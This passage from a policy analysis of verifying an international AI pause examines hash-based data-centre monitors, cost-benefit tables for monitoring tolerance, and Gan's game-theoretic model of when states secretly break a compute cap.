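Engineers could ease the trade-off by building monitors that reveal whether an operator is complying and very little else. Cankaya's design, like the earlier proposal to record a data centre's traffic as hashes, places small devices on the network cables and lets only the hashes leave the building. Inspectors later pick some of the hashes at random, and the operator must supply the matching data to a sealed on-site room, where each side's computers re-run the work. If the results match, a minimal verdict leaves the room, such as a list of the hashes that passed.

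The operator also has to know that the inspectors' devices are not smuggling data out. A splitter in the optical fibre gives the operator a copy of everything the devices send, and the operator recalculates the hashes to confirm that they contain nothing extra. Neither government has to trust a chip the other made, only the splitters and similar parts, which are simple enough to examine under a microscope.

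Some information would still leak, because an inspector's device could pass one bit with each deliberate failure, so Cankaya proposes an agreed limit on faults. Keeping the leak slow would protect some secrets better than others. At a thousand bits per second, stealing a model with a trillion parameters would take about 250 years. But a description of a new training method might fit on a few pages, and the same leak would carry about 11 megabytes a day, roughly the text of ten long novels (author's calculations).

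Friedman doubts that any such system can remove the need for trust. Governments would still have to trust each other's opening declarations, the bodies that settle disputes, and the other side's willingness not to use inspections for spying. Cankaya similarly concedes that the design depends on guards and physical inspection of the equipment.

Plan A would require companies to publish their research, which would leave inspectors fewer commercial secrets to steal, though Kokotajlo would keep customers' conversations private. Published methods also help a hidden project, so a government that chooses full transparency to make inspections easier can tolerate fewer hidden chips.

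### When to stop tightening

Tighter monitoring is worth paying for as long as each further gain in accuracy reduces expected harm by more than it costs. Expected harm is the chance that a state cheats multiplied by the harm from the largest overrun that monitoring could miss. The costs include equipment, lost computing, exposed secrets and disputes. This test applies to each step separately, so negotiators shouldn't justify a tolerance of 10 percent by comparing it with no monitoring at all.

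Suppose there is a 10 percent chance each year that a state secretly uses all the slack in a cap on training runs, and that each month of its head start costs its rivals $50 billion. The head starts in the table assume that algorithms improve 3.5-fold a year. Suppose also that the world spends $1 trillion a year on data centres. As the tolerance tightens, the cost of monitoring equipment rises from 0.1 to 0.5 to 1 percent of that spending, and the cost of lost computing rises from nothing to 1 to 5 percent.

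| Largest missed overrun | Head start | Expected harm a year | Cost of monitoring a year | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 6.6 months | $33 billion | $1 billion | $34 billion |
| 1.3 | 2.5 months | $12.5 billion | $15 billion | $27.5 billion |
| 1.1 | 0.9 months | $4.5 billion | $60 billion | $64.5 billion |

(Author's illustration. None of the inputs for harm is a measurement, and the costs leave out secrets and disputes.)

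Tightening the tolerance from 2x to 30 percent costs $14 billion and prevents $20.5 billion of expected harm, so it is worth doing. Tightening it further to 10 percent costs another $45 billion and prevents only $8 billion more. That second step would be worth paying for only if a month's head start cost rivals about $280 billion, or if engineers eliminated the lost computing, which would reduce the step's cost to $5 billion. In this example, research on faster verification software is worth more than better meters.

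Someone who thinks an overrun could end in human extinction will put the stake higher than $50 billion a month. If the stake is high enough, every monitoring step that money can buy is worth taking, and secrecy and false alarms, rather than cost, limit how tight monitoring can be.

### A lower cap instead

Negotiators can instead keep the existing monitoring and lower the cap to leave a safety margin. If inspectors might miss a developer using twice the cap, the cap would be half the dangerous level. In the example above, this would be the better choice if the capability lawful developers gave up was worth less to the world than the extra $59 billion a year needed to reach a 10 percent tolerance.

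A lower cap requires no extra access to data centres, which makes it attractive when secrecy is the obstacle. Scher and colleagues, who propose one of the lowest caps, list the drawbacks of their agreement as forgone benefits from AI, losses to industry and financial markets, and the end of the American technological lead. They also think verification could leak sensitive information, since even a low cap needs inspectors.

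A safety margin does not reduce a cheater's lead over its rivals, so governments that fear each other still have to pay for more accurate monitoring or a faster response.

### Gan's model of the decision to cheat

The example above fixes the chance of cheating at 10 percent, but that chance depends on the monitoring, because a state that expects inspectors to catch it has less reason to try. Gan models this decision for the leader and follower of the earlier calculation, either of which can now secretly break the pause. The model gives each country a payoff for every combination of choices:

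| | Payoff to the country | How Gan calculates it |
|---|---|---|
| Both pause | 2.5 | 0.9 × (1 + 2) − 0.2 |
| It advances and the other keeps waiting | 3.2 | 0.8 × (1 + 4) − 0.8 |
| Both race | 1.0 | 0.6 × (1 + 2) − 0.8 |
| It waits while the other advances | 0.6 | 0.8 × 1 − 0.2 |

In each formula, the first number is the chance of avoiding a catastrophe, which is 90 percent if neither country advances, 80 percent if one does and 60 percent if both do. Surviving is worth 1 to each country. Control over the future is worth another 4, which the countries split equally unless one breaks out alone. The last number is the cost of developing AI (0.8) or of pausing (0.2).

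Without monitoring, each country does better by advancing whatever the other does. It gets 3.2 instead of 2.5 if the other holds back, and 1.0 instead of 0.6 if the other advances. Both therefore advance and get 1.0, although both would prefer the 2.5 they would get if both held back.

With monitoring, a cheater may fail. If inspectors find the secret programme in time, the other country restarts its own development, and the cheater gets 1.0 instead of 3.2. The threat is credible because racing (1.0) beats waiting (0.6). If p is the chance of a timely discovery, cheating doesn't pay when:

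p × 1.0 + (1 − p) × 3.2 ≤ 2.5

Monitoring deters a breakout when the probability of detecting it, p, is at least 0.7/2.2, or about 32 percent. Inspectors can therefore deter breakouts even if they would miss two-thirds of them.

"In time" means within the response window, which for a cheating follower is the time it needs to catch up with the paused leader, less the time the leader needs to restart. Monitoring produces discoveries at an average rate of m a month, so the chance of one within a window of w months is 1 − e^(−mw). Setting that equal to 32 percent gives the monitoring needed to deter cheating:

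m = 0.383 / w

A window of 12 months requires 0.032 discoveries a month, or one every 31 months on average. Halving the window doubles the monitoring needed.

Each country must also prefer cooperating to racing after paying for monitoring. Cooperation is worth 1.5 more than racing (2.5 − 1.0), and monitoring that makes m discoveries a month costs each country 27m in the same units. Neither will therefore pay for more than 1.5/27, or 0.056, discoveries a month. The agreement needs more monitoring than that if the window is shorter than 6.9 months.

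### The window closes as compute grows

The window shrinks during the pause even if both countries comply, because compute doubles every six months and a secret programme that starts later catches up sooner. The monitoring bill therefore rises:

| Months into the pause | Response window | Monitoring bill for each country | Does cooperation hold? |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 12.0 months | 0.86 | Yes |
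| 6 | 10.3 months | 1.01 | Yes |
| 12 | 8.6 months | 1.20 | Yes |
| 18 | 7.1 months | 1.46 | Yes |
| 24 | 5.7 months | 1.80 | No |

(The bill is the author's calculation from Gan's payoffs. Cooperation holds while the bill is below 1.5.)

The bill reaches 1.5 at month 18.9. After that, inspectors could still deter cheating, but each country would rather race than pay them. The date moves a great deal when Gan changes the assumptions:

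| Change to the example | Last month in which cooperation holds |
|---|---|
| None | 18.9 |
| Monitoring costs half as much | 31.8 |
| Monitoring costs twice as much | Never holds |
| The leader needs one month to restart | 14.8 |
| The leader needs two months to restart | 10.9 |
| Compute doubles every three months | 10.9 |
| The follower matches the leader's safety research | 25.5 |
| The follower has as much compute as the leader | Never holds |

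The model's range ends at 31.8 months. By then, too little of the three-year pause remains for a cheater to catch up before the leader's scheduled restart.

The last row matters for the United States and China if China's compute grows. A follower six months behind with equal compute catches up in 4.4 months instead of 12, and deterring it takes about 2.7 times as much monitoring. At half the baseline cost, an agreement between such countries could at least begin.

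Gan counts only the resources that monitoring uses, while Coe and Vaynman treat those as negligible and count only the loss of security. A real treaty would involve both. In Gan's example, a unit of monitoring costs 27, and cooperation cannot start if it costs more than 47. Exposure to foreign inspectors would be enough to prevent the agreement if it hurt a government three-quarters as much as paying for them and grew in proportion to the monitoring (author's calculation).

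### What the 32 percent does and does not buy

When monitoring is only just strict enough to deter cheating, a country that cheats anyway succeeds 68 percent of the time. This is harmless if every government calculates as the model assumes, but it is a serious weakness if a government misjudges the odds, values victory more than its rivals think, or has a leader who wants to gamble.

Governments in the example would not pay for much more certainty. The most monitoring they would accept at the start of the pause gives a 49 percent chance of discovering cheating within the 12-month window. Cutting a cheater's chance of success to 5 percent would take 4.5 times as much monitoring, which would have to become about 78 percent cheaper before governments agreed to pay for it (author's calculations). Deterring cheating therefore takes far less monitoring than reliably warning of it, and a treaty's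 drafters need to decide which the treaty should do.

The payoffs are assumptions, and Gan writes that no evidence guides the values assigned to survival and control. If control were worth 8 instead of 4, deterrence would need a 50 percent chance of discovery, and cooperation would end at about month 11 (author's calculation).

The perceived danger of AI also affects how long cooperation lasts. When Gan replaces the mild risks in the payoffs with an 80 percent chance that a race ends in catastrophe, the leader would rather keep waiting than restart after a breakout. The follower knows this, so no amount of monitoring deters it. Safety research during the pause lowers this risk, and the threat to restart becomes credible after about six months. Cooperation then holds only until month 10.4. If a race carries a 28 percent risk instead, the threat is credible from the first day, but cooperation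 is worth so little that it ends almost immediately.

The model also assumes that inspectors never raise a false alarm and that a timely discovery fully restores the race. False alarms would weaken deterrence, as in the earlier calculation of penalties. Renewing the treaty repeatedly could strengthen deterrence, because each country would have more future cooperation to lose.

### A tolerance that shrinks

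Gan's window changes how negotiators should set a tolerance for hidden chips. The earlier calculation showed how much of its normal research compute a follower could hide without catching up before the leader had time to respond. That amount is fixed for any given warning time. But in Gan's example a country's total compute quadruples every year, so the amount's share of the total falls each year to a quarter of what it was.

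| Warning time the leader needs | Tolerable hidden share at the start | After one year | After two years |
|---|---|---|---|
| 12 months | 100 percent | 25 percent | 6 percent |
| 18 months | 16 percent | 4 percent | 1 percent |
| 24 months | 3 percent | 0.7 percent | 0.2 percent |

(Author's calculations from Gan's constant-speed formula. Shares are of the follower's normal research compute at each date.)

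If the accounting error stays at the same percentage while the total stock of chips grows, a state can hide more chips each year, whereas a stock hidden at the start is no more dangerous two years later. A treaty that sets its tolerance as a number of H100e would avoid this growing risk, but inspectors would then have to become four times more accurate each year in percentage terms.

A faster response would make up for much of this. One year into the pause, a leader that needs 18 months of warning can tolerate a hidden share of 4 percent, and one that needs 12 months can tolerate 25 percent. None of the improvements in instruments described so far raises the tolerance as much. A leader could respond faster if it kept research teams together and training plans ready. These preparations would also help the leader itself break out, and Gan finds that the agreement ends at month 12.4 if the leader's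 own breakout becomes quicker as compute grows.

Negotiators could stop the window from shrinking by freezing the total number of chips, but would lose whatever the additional chips would have produced. The AI Futures Project would let compute grow and rely on what it calls "mutually assured compute destruction". Kokotajlo argues that after years of growth, countries that abandoned the deal would race with ten or even a hundred times more compute than before it. He therefore wants the data centres built since the deal to be destroyed if it breaks down. That would remove the declared chips from the race but leave any hidden ones running, and they would make up a larger share of the chips that remained.
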